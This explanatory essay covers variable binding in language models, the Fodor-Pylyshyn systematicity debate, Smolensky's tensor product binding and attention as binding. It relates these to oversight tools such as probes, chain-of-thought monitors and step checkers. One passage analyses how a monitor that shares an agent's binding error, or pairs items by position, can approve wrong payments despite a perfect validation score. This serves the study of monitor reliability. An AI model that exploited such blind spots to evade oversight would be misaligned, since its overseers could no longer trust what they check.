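# Variable binding in language models and the generalization of reasoning oversight

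## What is variable binding, and why does oversight depend on it?

Variable binding means linking a variable to its value, or an entity to its attribute, for as long as the context requires. Language models have to do this whenever a question involves several people, numbers or files. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gives a simple example: "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?"

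The answer is Ann. People find it easily, but a list of the words in the text would not be enough to produce it. "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" contains exactly the same words, and there the answer is Pete. A procedure given only the set of words must give the same answer for both texts, so it gets at least one of them wrong. General knowledge doesn't help either, because being named Ann doesn't make someone more likely to love pie. The answer depends on which person is paired with which food, and only the text provides that information.

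### Variables, values and new combinations

A variable is a name or slot that can stand for different things at different times, and its value is whatever it currently stands for. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) explains that in an ordinary computer, the variable works as an address in memory and the value is what the machine stores there. A program that adds x and y can therefore use the same instructions for 3 + 4 and 12 + 9, because it reads whatever values are stored at the two addresses. A variable can also get its value through a chain of other variables. For example, if k = 2, j = k and w = j, finding the value of w takes three steps.

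The text about Pete and Ann contains no variable, but the task has the same form because "the one who loves pie" is a slot that Ann fills. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore classify such questions as variable binding tasks.

Coreference and grammatical agreement also link words, but neither is variable binding. In "John left. He said he was ill", an example of coreference from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaphora*, "he" refers to the man whom "John" refers to. In "Every male lawyer believes he is smart", however, "he" acts as a variable, because it refers to nobody in particular and takes each lawyer in turn as its value. In "The key to the cabinets is rusty", an example of agreement from Oliver's Notes' *Binding*, the verb is singular because "key" is singular, and nothing receives a value. Neuroscientists also speak of a binding problem in vision, which is how the brain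 joins an object's shape, color and motion when different areas process them. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* recounts how Feldman separated that problem from variable binding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) defines compositionality as the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. Systematicity means that a speaker or machine that can handle some combinations of parts can also handle related ones. For example, someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally understand "the dog is awake". Compositionality may explain systematicity, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that systematicity does not entail compositionality. It is unclear how systematic even people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia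 of Philosophy asks whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch".

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based their 1988 argument against neural networks as models of the mind on systematicity, which has since become a standard for judging AI systems. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "the octopus ate the fish" and "the fish ate the octopus". To handle both sentences, a system has to bind the roles of eater and eaten from the structure of the sentence, not from what octopuses usually eat.

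A recombined problem has familiar parts but a new combination, length or structure. Suppose a model was trained on lists that pair two people with two foods, and Ann was always paired with pie. Ann with jam is then a new combination. A list of twenty people is a new length, and it raises the binding load, the number of bindings that the model must hold at once. "Ann loves whatever Pete loves" is a new structure, because the answer now takes two steps. Recombined problems are usually out of distribution, meaning they come from a different range of cases than the training or validation problems. Other out-of-distribution problems have new parts, such as a list in an alphabet absent from the model's training data.

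### Source, use and distractor

A good test of binding needs a tempting wrong answer. The scheme in Oliver's Notes divides each test case into a source, a use and a distractor. The source is the place that determines the answer, the use is the point where the system needs it, and the distractor is a wrong candidate that is closer or more prominent. If the question about Pete and Ann is "Who loves jam?", the source is "Pete loves jam", the use is the question, and the distractor is Ann, whose name comes last. A model that always named the last person would answer "Who loves pie?" correctly, so that question alone can't show whether the model has bound the pairs.

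Test designers therefore work with minimal pairs, two inputs that differ in a single word. "Who loves pie?" and "Who loves jam?" form such a pair, and the last-name shortcut gets only one of them right. In the agreement example the designer changes "key" to "keys". A model that copies its verb from the nearest noun, "cabinets", will be right about the keys and wrong about the key. The same design works in code and in logic:

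| Domain | Source | Use | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in a text | "Pete loves jam" | "Who loves jam?" | Ann |
| Agreement | "key" | the choice of "is" or "are" | "cabinets" |
| Code | the line that defines `total` | `return total` | `count`, which a nearby line defines |
| Logic | A, A → B, B → C | the conclusion C | D → C, when nothing establishes D |

Agreement involves no variable, but it appears in the table because its test has the same structure as the others. A model that passes all four kinds of test follows the right source in each. It may use different internal mechanisms to do so, and success on agreement does not guarantee success on code.

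### How a transformer moves information

Most present-day language models are transformers, a network design with no built-in binding operation. Whatever binding they do, they have learned. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96. A layer does not replace the vector at a token position but adds to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

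$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms each position separately, while attention (Attn) moves information between positions. Because each step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. The stream may have tens of thousands of dimensions in a large model, and a single component of the attention layer often uses only 64 or 128 of them, so different kinds of information can occupy separate parts of the same vector. Wu and colleagues point out that a model might learn to use this space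 as read/write memory, much as a computer uses memory addresses.

These components are attention heads, which run in parallel. At each position, a head compares a query vector from that position with key vectors from the positions it can attend to, and converts the matches into weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to sum value vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. For example, at the end of "Who loves pie?", a head might put most of its weight on "pie" in the second clause and copy information about Ann from there.

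An attention head can read only from the current position and earlier ones, so information flows only from left to right (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The model is trained to predict the next token, which would be pointless if it could look ahead. Because "jam" comes after "Pete", the residual stream at "Pete" can never contain information about jam, but the stream at "jam" can contain information about both. Whatever ties Pete specifically to jam can therefore be complete only at "jam" or later. It may take the form of an abstract tag that both positions carry, which Feng and Steinhardt (2023) call a binding ID in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*

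### Interchange interventions

A vector can contain information that the model does not use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers perform an interchange intervention, in which they replace an internal activation with the one from another input and observe the effect on the output. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that this method is also called activation patching or causal tracing.

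Take the original text, "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", and a second one, "Tim loves pie, Joe loves tea. Who loves pie?" The model's answers are Ann and Tim. The researcher runs the model on the second text and saves the residual stream at its last token, at some middle layer. Then the researcher runs the original text, overwrites the stream at the same place with the saved vector, and lets the remaining layers finish. The new answer is informative about what the vector contributed:

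- Pete would mean that it carried a position, "the first clause", which the later layers then looked up in the original text.
- Tim would mean that it already carried the finished answer.
- Ann is ambiguous. The vector may have carried the word "pie", which leads back to Ann in the original, or it may have carried nothing that mattered.

The test uses a pattern that *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, presents with similar sentences. Lists of four or more pairs remove the ambiguity, because a researcher can arrange the two texts so that each hypothesis predicts a different answer, and none of these is the answer the model gives without intervention. The layer also matters. If it is too early, the last position has not yet gathered what it needs from the rest of the text, and if it is too late, only the finished answer is left to move.

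### Probes, monitors and step checkers

Oversight of reasoning means checking both a model's answers or actions and how it arrives at them. The model being checked is called the target model. The three kinds of tool discussed here differ in what they take as input.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the target model's activations as input. In the simplest case, it computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is an activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns from labeled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. An overseer might train one to read off which file an agent is about to delete. Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. Somebody with the right equipment might recover the word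 from the ripples, even though the pond does not use it.

A chain-of-thought monitor, often another language model, reads the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer (its chain of thought) and looks for signs of trouble. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines an ideal monitor, which knows exactly how the target model would act after any given prompt and reasoning, and contrasts it with practical monitors, which can only approximate this. Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer, while monitorability is the degree to which a given monitor can detect a given property from what it sees. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes these two easily confused properties and assesses monitorability by whether a person can follow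 the text and whether it contains all the reasoning that the answer needed.

A step checker judges a solution line by line. It is usually a process reward model, which scores each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes this from an outcome reward model, which scores only the complete response. The checkers in *ScalePRM* (2025) mark each step correct or incorrect and then judge the final answer; one version writes a justification before each mark. These step checkers are not proof checkers. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a process reward model is itself a learned model with its own biases and miscalibration.

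Evaluators often grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. Suppose two bad solutions receive suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two good ones receive 0.6 and 0.1. The bad solution scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a bad and a good solution, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not determine the score at which a detector should raise an alarm, and it can change when the detector is tested on different cases.

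### Whose binding failed?

Suppose a company's payment agent receives the instruction "Pay invoice A from account 1 and invoice B from account 2", and it pays invoice B from account 1. The amount is right, and the instruction mentions both the invoice and the account, but the target model bound invoice B to the wrong account. A probe that only detects whether account 2 is present in the activations would miss the error, since the instruction mentions account 2 whether or not the model pairs it correctly. A monitor that reads the instruction and the payment can catch the error, provided it correctly tracks which account goes with which invoice.

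If the agent pays correctly but the monitor mixes up the accounts, the monitor raises a false alarm. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) accounts for failures in either the target model or the monitor by treating monitoring as a chain of five conditions. The chain can break because the target model's reasoning no longer passes through readable text or because the monitor is weak.

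The worst case is when the agent and its monitor make the same binding mistake. Suppose the instruction is "Account 2 is for invoice B. Account 1 is for invoice A. Pay invoice B." The source is the first sentence, the use is the order to pay, and the distractor is account 1, the account mentioned last. An agent that picks the distractor charges account 1. A monitor that makes the same mistake approves the payment, and its approval looks the same as approval of a correct payment. Written reasoning may not help. If the agent writes "invoice B goes with account 1", the sentence may be faithful to its computation, but the monitor still has to bind the invoice to the right account in the instruction to see that the sentence is false. A step checker also has to bind correctly when a later line mentions "the balance of that account".

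A good test score would not rule this out. Suppose the company validates its monitor on a thousand past cases, each with two invoices and two accounts in matching order, and in some of them the agent paid from the wrong account. A monitor that pairs the first invoice with the first account and the second with the second would reach an AUROC of 1. That score would be accurate for these cases, because pairing by position gives the same answers here as real binding. But if the accounts were listed in reverse order, or two invoices shared an account, the monitor would start approving wrong payments, even though the list contained no new words.

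## Why did critics say neural networks could not bind systematically?

A monitor that pairs invoices with accounts by their order can pass a long test without binding anything. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that gaps of this kind are what one should expect from neural networks in general. Their paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, was an attack on connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. They defended the Classical view, on which the mind works on structured symbols much as a digital computer does. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

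1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. Networks have no such parts, unless they implement a Classical system.
4. So connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or only describes the hardware on which a Classical mind runs.

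### The case for each premise

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the first premise with a phrase book. A tourist who memorizes one can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is separate. Native speakers don't have gaps like that in the sentences they can form, though they do in their vocabulary, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". Inference seems just as regular. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from a sentence saying that he and one other person went, and from one saying that he and three others went, can also infer it from one saying that he and two others went.

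The second premise depends on Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a Classical system, in which complex representations literally contain simpler ones and operations apply to anything of the right form. A rule that turns P&Q into P works on both A&B and (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F). If "John loves the girl" has the form noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, a system that can build it can also build "the girl loves John" with no extra learning.

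A network can have a node labeled "A&B" that excites a node labeled "A". The labels are only for the reader. The "A&B" node doesn't contain the "A" node, so this connection gives no reason to expect another from "C&D" to "C". Splitting thoughts into features doesn't help if one feature stands for John-as-lover and another for the-girl-as-loved, because the John-as-lover feature then has no more in common with a John-as-loved feature than with a "has a handle" feature.

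A connectionist could promise to build only networks that have both nodes or neither. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the connectionist must still explain what mechanism makes every network turn out that way, and the only one they knew of was a Classical architecture.

### Do the premises hold?

Fodor and Pylyshyn qualify the first premise. They concede that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are, and they set idioms aside, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". They also exempt differences in length, and would not be surprised by a mind that could handle a short inference but not a longer one of the same logical type.

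That exemption matters because it could also apply to networks. Two leading connectionists, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, had pointed out that people can barely process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory, and noted that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. Similarly, a language model that binds four pairs correctly but fails at twenty may have a general procedure and too little capacity to apply it to that many pairs.

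Some evidence that thought is systematic comes from children. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite Steven Pinker's finding that children never go through a stage in which noun phrases have one internal structure as subjects and another as objects. For animals, they offered only a bet that none can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle and yet be unable to learn the reverse. Critics have continued to deny that thought is systematic, and *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends the claim against them. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the disagreement as partly about whether a model should match an idealized symbol system or people, who are sometimes unsystematic. Thought does seem to have a strong tendency to be systematic about simple relations between familiar things. That tendency still needs explaining, but something less rigid than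 a symbol system might explain it.

The second premise is an inference to the best explanation, as Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledge when they remark that no other explanations seem to be available. But a Classical architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity either. A Classical machine could have a grammar that allows "John" only as a subject and "the girl" only as an object. It would have constituents and structure-sensitive rules, yet it couldn't produce "the girl loves John". The philosopher Robert Hadley similarly argued that Classical architectures do no better than some connectionist ones by the standard that critics applied to networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn's best answer is that such gaps are normal in a network but require special provisions in a Classical theory. This only makes systematicity more expected under a Classical theory.

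The third premise was challenged first. Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had already made many attempts to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer such cases with the other half of the dilemma, which is that those networks implement a Classical system.

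This half of the dilemma matters to psychologists, who want to know whether connectionism is a rival theory of the mind. It matters much less to someone overseeing an AI system, who would be very glad if a language model turned out to implement a reliable symbol processor. The overseer's concern is that a network might look systematic on the tested cases but fail on others.

### Marcus and the digit that never changed

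The psychologist Gary Marcus tested this worry in a 1998 article and then in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2001), asking whether a network can learn a rule that holds for items outside its training data. His simplest rule was to copy the input. The network receives a binary number and must output the same number, but every training example is even, such as 1010 or 0100. When given 1111, people who have seen the same examples generally answer 1111, while the network tends to answer 1110.

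The reason lies in back-propagation, the standard training method, which changes each connection weight by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, \delta_j\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of the sending unit, $\delta_j$ is the error signal at the receiving unit, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Even numbers end in 0, so the input unit for the last digit always has $a_i = 0$. Its outgoing weights never change from their random starting values. Meanwhile the last output unit should be off in every example, and training teaches it to stay off. What the network learns about the other three digits doesn't carry over, because each output unit has its own incoming weights. A person who grasps the rule $f(x) = x$ binds $x$ to whatever turns up. This network has learned four separate habits, one for each digit.

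Marcus objected only to neural networks trained by back-propagation with little built-in structure, and he complained that people took this as an argument against all networks. Transformers also learn by back-propagation, but an attention head uses the same matrices at every position. A head that has learned to copy a vector from one position to another can therefore copy "Ann" from a position where it never appeared in training, provided that "Ann" already has a useful vector. A token that never occurred in training has no such vector, and Marcus's argument still applies fully to it. So in transformers, his argument is more of a problem for new tokens than for new combinations of familiar ones.

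### Tensor products, step by step

Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack prompted the physicist turned cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky to work out how a network could hold bindings as patterns of activity. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, starts by splitting a structure into roles and fillers. In "John loves Mary" the lover role has the filler John, and the loved role has the filler Mary. (The verb would have a role too, but it is the same in both of the sentences compared here.)

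Suppose each filler is a list of three features, male, female and human, so that John is $J = (1, 0, 1)$ and Mary is $M = (0, 1, 1)$. Adding them gives $(1, 1, 2)$ for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so addition alone loses the binding between fillers and roles. Smolensky's remedy is to multiply each filler by its role before adding. The tensor product $f \otimes r$ of a filler and a role is a grid containing the product of each number in $f$ with each number in $r$. The sum of these grids represents the sentence.

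Let the lover role be $r_L = (1, 0)$ and the loved role $r_B = (0, 1)$. These vectors are orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is zero. Then "John loves Mary" becomes

$$J \otimes r_L + M \otimes r_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

while "Mary loves John" becomes

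$$M \otimes r_L + J \otimes r_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The grids differ, so they preserve the binding. Multiplying a grid by $r_L$ shows who does the loving, a step Smolensky calls unbinding. Here it picks out the left column, which is $(1, 0, 1)$, the vector for John, in the first sentence and $(0, 1, 1)$, the vector for Mary, in the second.

Now let the roles overlap. The lover role stays at $(1, 0)$, but the loved role becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. It still has length 1, and its inner product with the lover role is 0.6. "John loves Mary" is now

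$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying by the lover role gives

$$(1,\ 0.6,\ 1.6) = J + 0.6\,M$$

So the question "Who loves?" now returns John with six tenths of Mary mixed in. For "Mary loves John" it returns Mary with six tenths of John. Comparing $(1, 0.6, 1.6)$ with each filler by inner product still favors John, but by 2.6 to 2.2. With orthogonal roles it was 2 to 1. A little noise could now tip the answer to Mary. In general, Smolensky proves that the wrong filler enters with weight

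$$\frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{r_i \cdot r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the role in question and $r_j$ the role that intrudes. The more alike the two roles are, the more their fillers mix.

This leak came from multiplying the grid by the role vector itself, and the fillers can still be recovered exactly. Smolensky also proves that a better reading method recovers every filler as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. For the lover role, this method uses the vector $(1, -0.75)$, whose inner product is 1 with $(1, 0)$ and 0 with $(0.6, 0.8)$. Multiplying the grid by it gives $(1, 0, 1)$, which is John without any Mary. But a two-dimensional space has room for only two independent roles, so adding a third makes it impossible to recover all three fillers exactly.

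This gives the binding load a mathematical form. Smolensky considers random role vectors of length 1 in $N$ dimensions and estimates the average intrusion of one role into another as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi (N-1)}}$$

With 100 dimensions that is about 0.08, so the intrusions together reach the size of the correct answer at about 13 bindings. With 10,000 dimensions they reach it at about 126, so a hundred times as many dimensions hold only about ten times as many bindings. Smolensky calls the estimate very conservative, since it adds up the sizes of all the errors and in practice many of them cancel out. The estimate still shows that each new binding makes all the others slightly harder to read, whereas a memory with 13 slots is perfect up to 13 items and has no place for a 14th.

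Even with perfect role vectors, a network can confuse facts if its roles are poorly chosen. If it adds the grids for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sue", the sum contains John and Bill as lovers, and Mary and Sue as loved. "John loves Sue" and "Bill loves Mary" produce the same sum. Smolensky makes this point with the strings ax, bx, ay and by. To keep the two facts apart, the network must also link each lover to the right beloved, such as by using separate roles for each fact or a tag that the pair shares.

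### Are the constituents really there?

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, reprinted as Fodor and McLaughlin (1991). They stipulate that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. For example, writing "John loves Mary" requires writing "John". But in the grid with overlapping roles, no column is John's vector. The left column is a blend, and the network is never separately in the state $J \otimes r_L$. In the reconstruction in Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997), their main concern was causal. If the constituents do not occur, they can't cause anything, so the network's processes can't be sensitive to them, and the grid at most represents a structure that it doesn't have.

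The objection is weaker against the orthogonal example, where the left column is the vector for John. But then the columns are registers, like slots in a computer's memory, and a critic could say that the network implements a Classical design. Smolensky thought registers were hardly natural in a connectionist model, and wanted both roles and fillers spread over many units.

His later answer was to show what one can compute with such grids. In work on symbolic functions, Smolensky shows that a single linear transformation, carried out in parallel, can turn the encoding of one symbol structure into the encoding of another. The overlapping example is small enough to check. Multiply the grid for "John loves Mary" on the right by

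$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the result is the grid for "Mary loves John". The matrix turns each role vector into the other, so it would do the same for Bill and Sue, or for any other pair of fillers, including some that nobody had thought of when choosing the matrix. At no point does the computation extract John. This is a structure-sensitive operation on a blend, which is what Fodor and McLaughlin thought impossible. They could still answer that only the six numbers do any causal work, and that talk of John and Mary is a gloss. But the same is true of voltages in an ordinary computer.

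Aydede agrees that the causal question is serious, but notes that Fodor and McLaughlin support their view only by asking, in effect, how else structure could have effects. He returns a "Scotch verdict" of not proven. He also discusses an experiment in which David Chalmers trained a network to transform encoded sentences without unpacking them first, and he grants that the experiment faces serious technical difficulties. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) complains that it was unclear whether any of the models proposed since 1988 had met the challenge. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but holds that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (Fodor, 1997), Fodor maintained that Smolensky's solution still didn't work.

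An experiment could settle whether a constituent does causal work. If researchers found the component of a network's activity that seems to stand for John-as-lover, they could subtract it and add the corresponding component for Bill. If the constituent does causal work, the network should then answer "Bill" when asked who loves Mary, and still answer "Mary" when asked who is loved. The same procedure must also work for other names and sentences, and a random change of the same size should not have the same effect. If each name needed its own procedure, that would suggest the network works like a phrase book. Feng and Steinhardt's interventions on binding IDs provide evidence of this kind from real language models.

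Millière and Buckner add a test that uses the network's mistakes. Suppose the model answers wrongly and a probe reads the wrong value from its activations. If changing the activations to the right value also corrects the answer, there is good, though not conclusive, evidence that the wrong value caused the error. Applied to binding, the test would show that the model represented Mary as the lover and used that representation to answer. Such evidence would refute the claim that only constituents in Fodor and McLaughlin's strict sense can have effects, but not their definition itself, which they can make as strict as they like.

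### Degrees of systematicity

Whether a network can bind systematically is too imprecise a question to test. In 1994, Hadley proposed a scale of systematicity that depends on what was in the system's training data, and Vegner and colleagues recommend it for judging current models.

| Level | Training includes | The system can also handle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John", "Mary loves Jim" | "Mary loves John" |
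| Quasi | the same sentences, and some with embedded clauses, such as "Jim knows that John loves Mary" | "Jim knows that Mary loves John" |
| Strong | "Ann" only as object, as in "John loves Ann" | "Ann loves John" |

Weak systematicity covers new sentences in which every word is in a position where it appeared in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to clauses inside clauses, again with each word in a familiar position. Only a strongly systematic system can use a word in a position it never occupied in training. Hadley thought people came closest to this level. He also examined several networks that seemed to be counterexamples to Fodor and Pylyshyn, including Jeffrey Elman's and one by Mark St. John and James McClelland, focusing on how they learned language.

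The scale helps to interpret test results. The monitor discussed earlier was validated on payments in which account 1 always comes first and account 2 always second. If its training had the same pattern, it needs strong systematicity to handle a list in reverse order, and a perfect validation score does not show whether it has that ability. If each account had appeared in both positions during training, the reversed list would require only weak systematicity. Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity also does not enable a system to handle longer sentences, because a longer sentence must put at least one word in a new position.

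The scale is hard to apply to large language models because their training text is so vast that nobody can easily tell which words have appeared in which positions. Researchers who want a clear answer therefore train models on artificial languages, where they control every example.

### Behavior and representation

A system's answers might be systematic for reasons unrelated to its representations. Vegner and colleagues argue that much of the recent literature overlooks this. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was about representations, but most benchmarks measure behavior, and researchers then present the results as an answer to that challenge.

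Some animals have passed a test of relational reasoning without comparing relations. In one standard task, an animal sees a pair of red shapes and has to choose the matching pair, either two blue shapes or one red and one blue. The two blue shapes are correct because both pairs show the same relation, sameness. For years researchers took success as proof that an animal could reason about relations. Later experiments showed that some animals were responding to how much variety each display contained. Two identical shapes have no variety, so these animals could choose correctly by matching the amount of variety.

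If a test allows a shortcut like that, neither passing nor failing it is evidence about whether a model's representations are systematic. If the test rules out shortcuts and the model passes, Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that its representations are systematic. Vegner and colleagues note that the result is evidence for anyone who accepts that position, but that proving the representations are systematic requires looking inside the model. Finding systematic behavior without systematic representations would be a major discovery, since it would directly answer the 1988 challenge.

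A model that fails a good test may have no systematic representations, or it may have them and fail to use them, for instance because a later component scrambles the result. Vegner and colleagues compare the second case to a child who understands that a hidden toy still exists but is too distracted to reach for it. The difference matters to an overseer because, in the second case, a probe on the middle layers might read the correct binding while the model gives the wrong answer.

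### Is the dilemma false?

In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, Raphaël Millière argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn posed a false dichotomy between neural networks failing to generalize systematically and merely implementing a Classical architecture. He says modern networks can generalize in a human-like way to new combinations, and that mechanistic evidence suggests they do so by content-independent computation over representations with constituent structure. But he argues that they are not Classical machines, because they compose vectors instead of concatenating discrete symbols. They do this through what he calls fuzzy variable binding, which the attention mechanism makes possible.

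Aydede gave the best reply more than two decades before the transformers in question became famous. Fodor and Pylyshyn define a Classical system as one whose representations have constituents and whose processes respond to that structure. Aydede argues that any system meeting both conditions is a language-of-thought system, whether its constituents sit side by side like words on a page or overlap in a vector, because how the system stores them is a matter of implementation. Modern networks, as Millière describes them, seem to meet both conditions. If so, he has shown an interesting new way for networks to be Classical but has not resolved the dilemma.

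Aydede's reply seems right as a point about definitions, but it doesn't address the word "fuzzy". A Classical rule that turns P&Q into P does so every time, for every P. In the overlapping example above, reading out the lover gave John plus some of Mary, and how well the operation works depends on how similar the roles are. A system like this satisfies Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions only approximately. Smolensky had such cases in mind when he wrote that discrete symbol manipulation can only approximate the processes in a network. Definitions don't settle the factual question of whether a model's binding errors are random slips in an otherwise exact procedure or depend on how similar the roles are. Millière and Buckner themselves are more cautious than the talk, and say it is still debated whether transformers implement a Classical architecture.

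Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a mechanism also still applies, in a new form. Attention makes binding possible for a transformer, but the design does not guarantee that the trained model will bind every familiar pair in the same way. If a model does, its training must be the reason, and whether training succeeded has to be checked for each model.

### Attention as a binding operation

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes a more specific account of fuzzy binding. It draws on vector symbolic architectures, which developed from the tensor product but bind vectors without making the result any larger. The tensor product of a 1,000-number filler and a 1,000-number role has a million entries. A vector symbolic architecture might instead multiply the two lists entry by entry, which keeps the result at 1,000 numbers but means that unbinding recovers the filler only approximately.

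On his reading, the keys and queries of an attention head are roles, the values are fillers, and the attention weights carry out a soft unbinding. The residual stream stores many bindings at once, as a sum. The connection with Smolensky is closer than it may sound. Leave out the softmax, the step that turns matches into weights summing to 1, and attention simply is unbinding from a tensor product:

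$$\Big(\sum_j v_j \otimes k_j\Big)\, q = \sum_j (k_j \cdot q)\, v_j$$

Here $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at position $j$, and $q$ is the query. If the values are John and Mary, their keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the query is $(1, 0)$, the result is again $J + 0.6\,M$.

The softmax changes the amount of interference. With the usual scaling, these keys and this query give John a weight of 0.57 and Mary 0.43, which is a worse mixture than before. If the query vector is ten times as long, the weights become 0.94 and 0.06. A transformer can therefore suppress interference by producing larger scores, even when its roles overlap, which Smolensky's simple unbinding cannot do.

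Dhayalkar expects attention to bind well when keys are nearly orthogonal, when a head puts its weight on few positions, and when normalization keeps the vectors on a consistent scale. When these conditions fail, he predicts interference and confusion between variables, and inconsistent answers to logically related prompts. His paper is a conceptual synthesis that suggests metrics but reports no experiments.

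Errors of that sort are common in language models, but they are weak support for the proposal because many other accounts predict them too. Every attention head outputs a weighted mixture, whether or not it is binding anything. Dhayalkar's proposal makes a more distinctive prediction that a model should confuse two people more often the more similar their keys are in the heads that retrieve the answer, and that intervening to push those keys apart should remove the confusion.

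## How well do language models handle new combinations of familiar parts?

Since 2017, researchers have systematically measured how well networks answer recombined problems, which doesn't require knowing how the networks bind variables. The results seem to conflict, largely because a problem can be new in four ways. It can have a new combination, a new length, a new structure, or new fillers, which are other familiar words in the same form. For example, new fillers might turn "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" into "Rosa loves rice, Ivan loves figs". A model can handle one kind of novelty and fail on the others, so a single score for "compositional generalization" doesn't mean much.

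### SCAN and its successors

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni began the modern line of tests with *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), which introduced SCAN, a small artificial language of commands. A network has to turn "jump twice and walk right" into the actions JUMP JUMP RTURN WALK. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the standard design before transformers.

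The networks were almost perfect when the commands were divided at random between training and test. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that the same networks did very badly on two harder divisions. One required longer action sequences than any in training. In the other, the training data had "walk", "run" and "look" in all kinds of commands but "jump" only by itself, and the test used commands like "jump twice". People can handle such combinations even with an invented word. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that anyone who learns that "dax" is a verb can use "dax twice and then dax again" without knowing what "dax" means.

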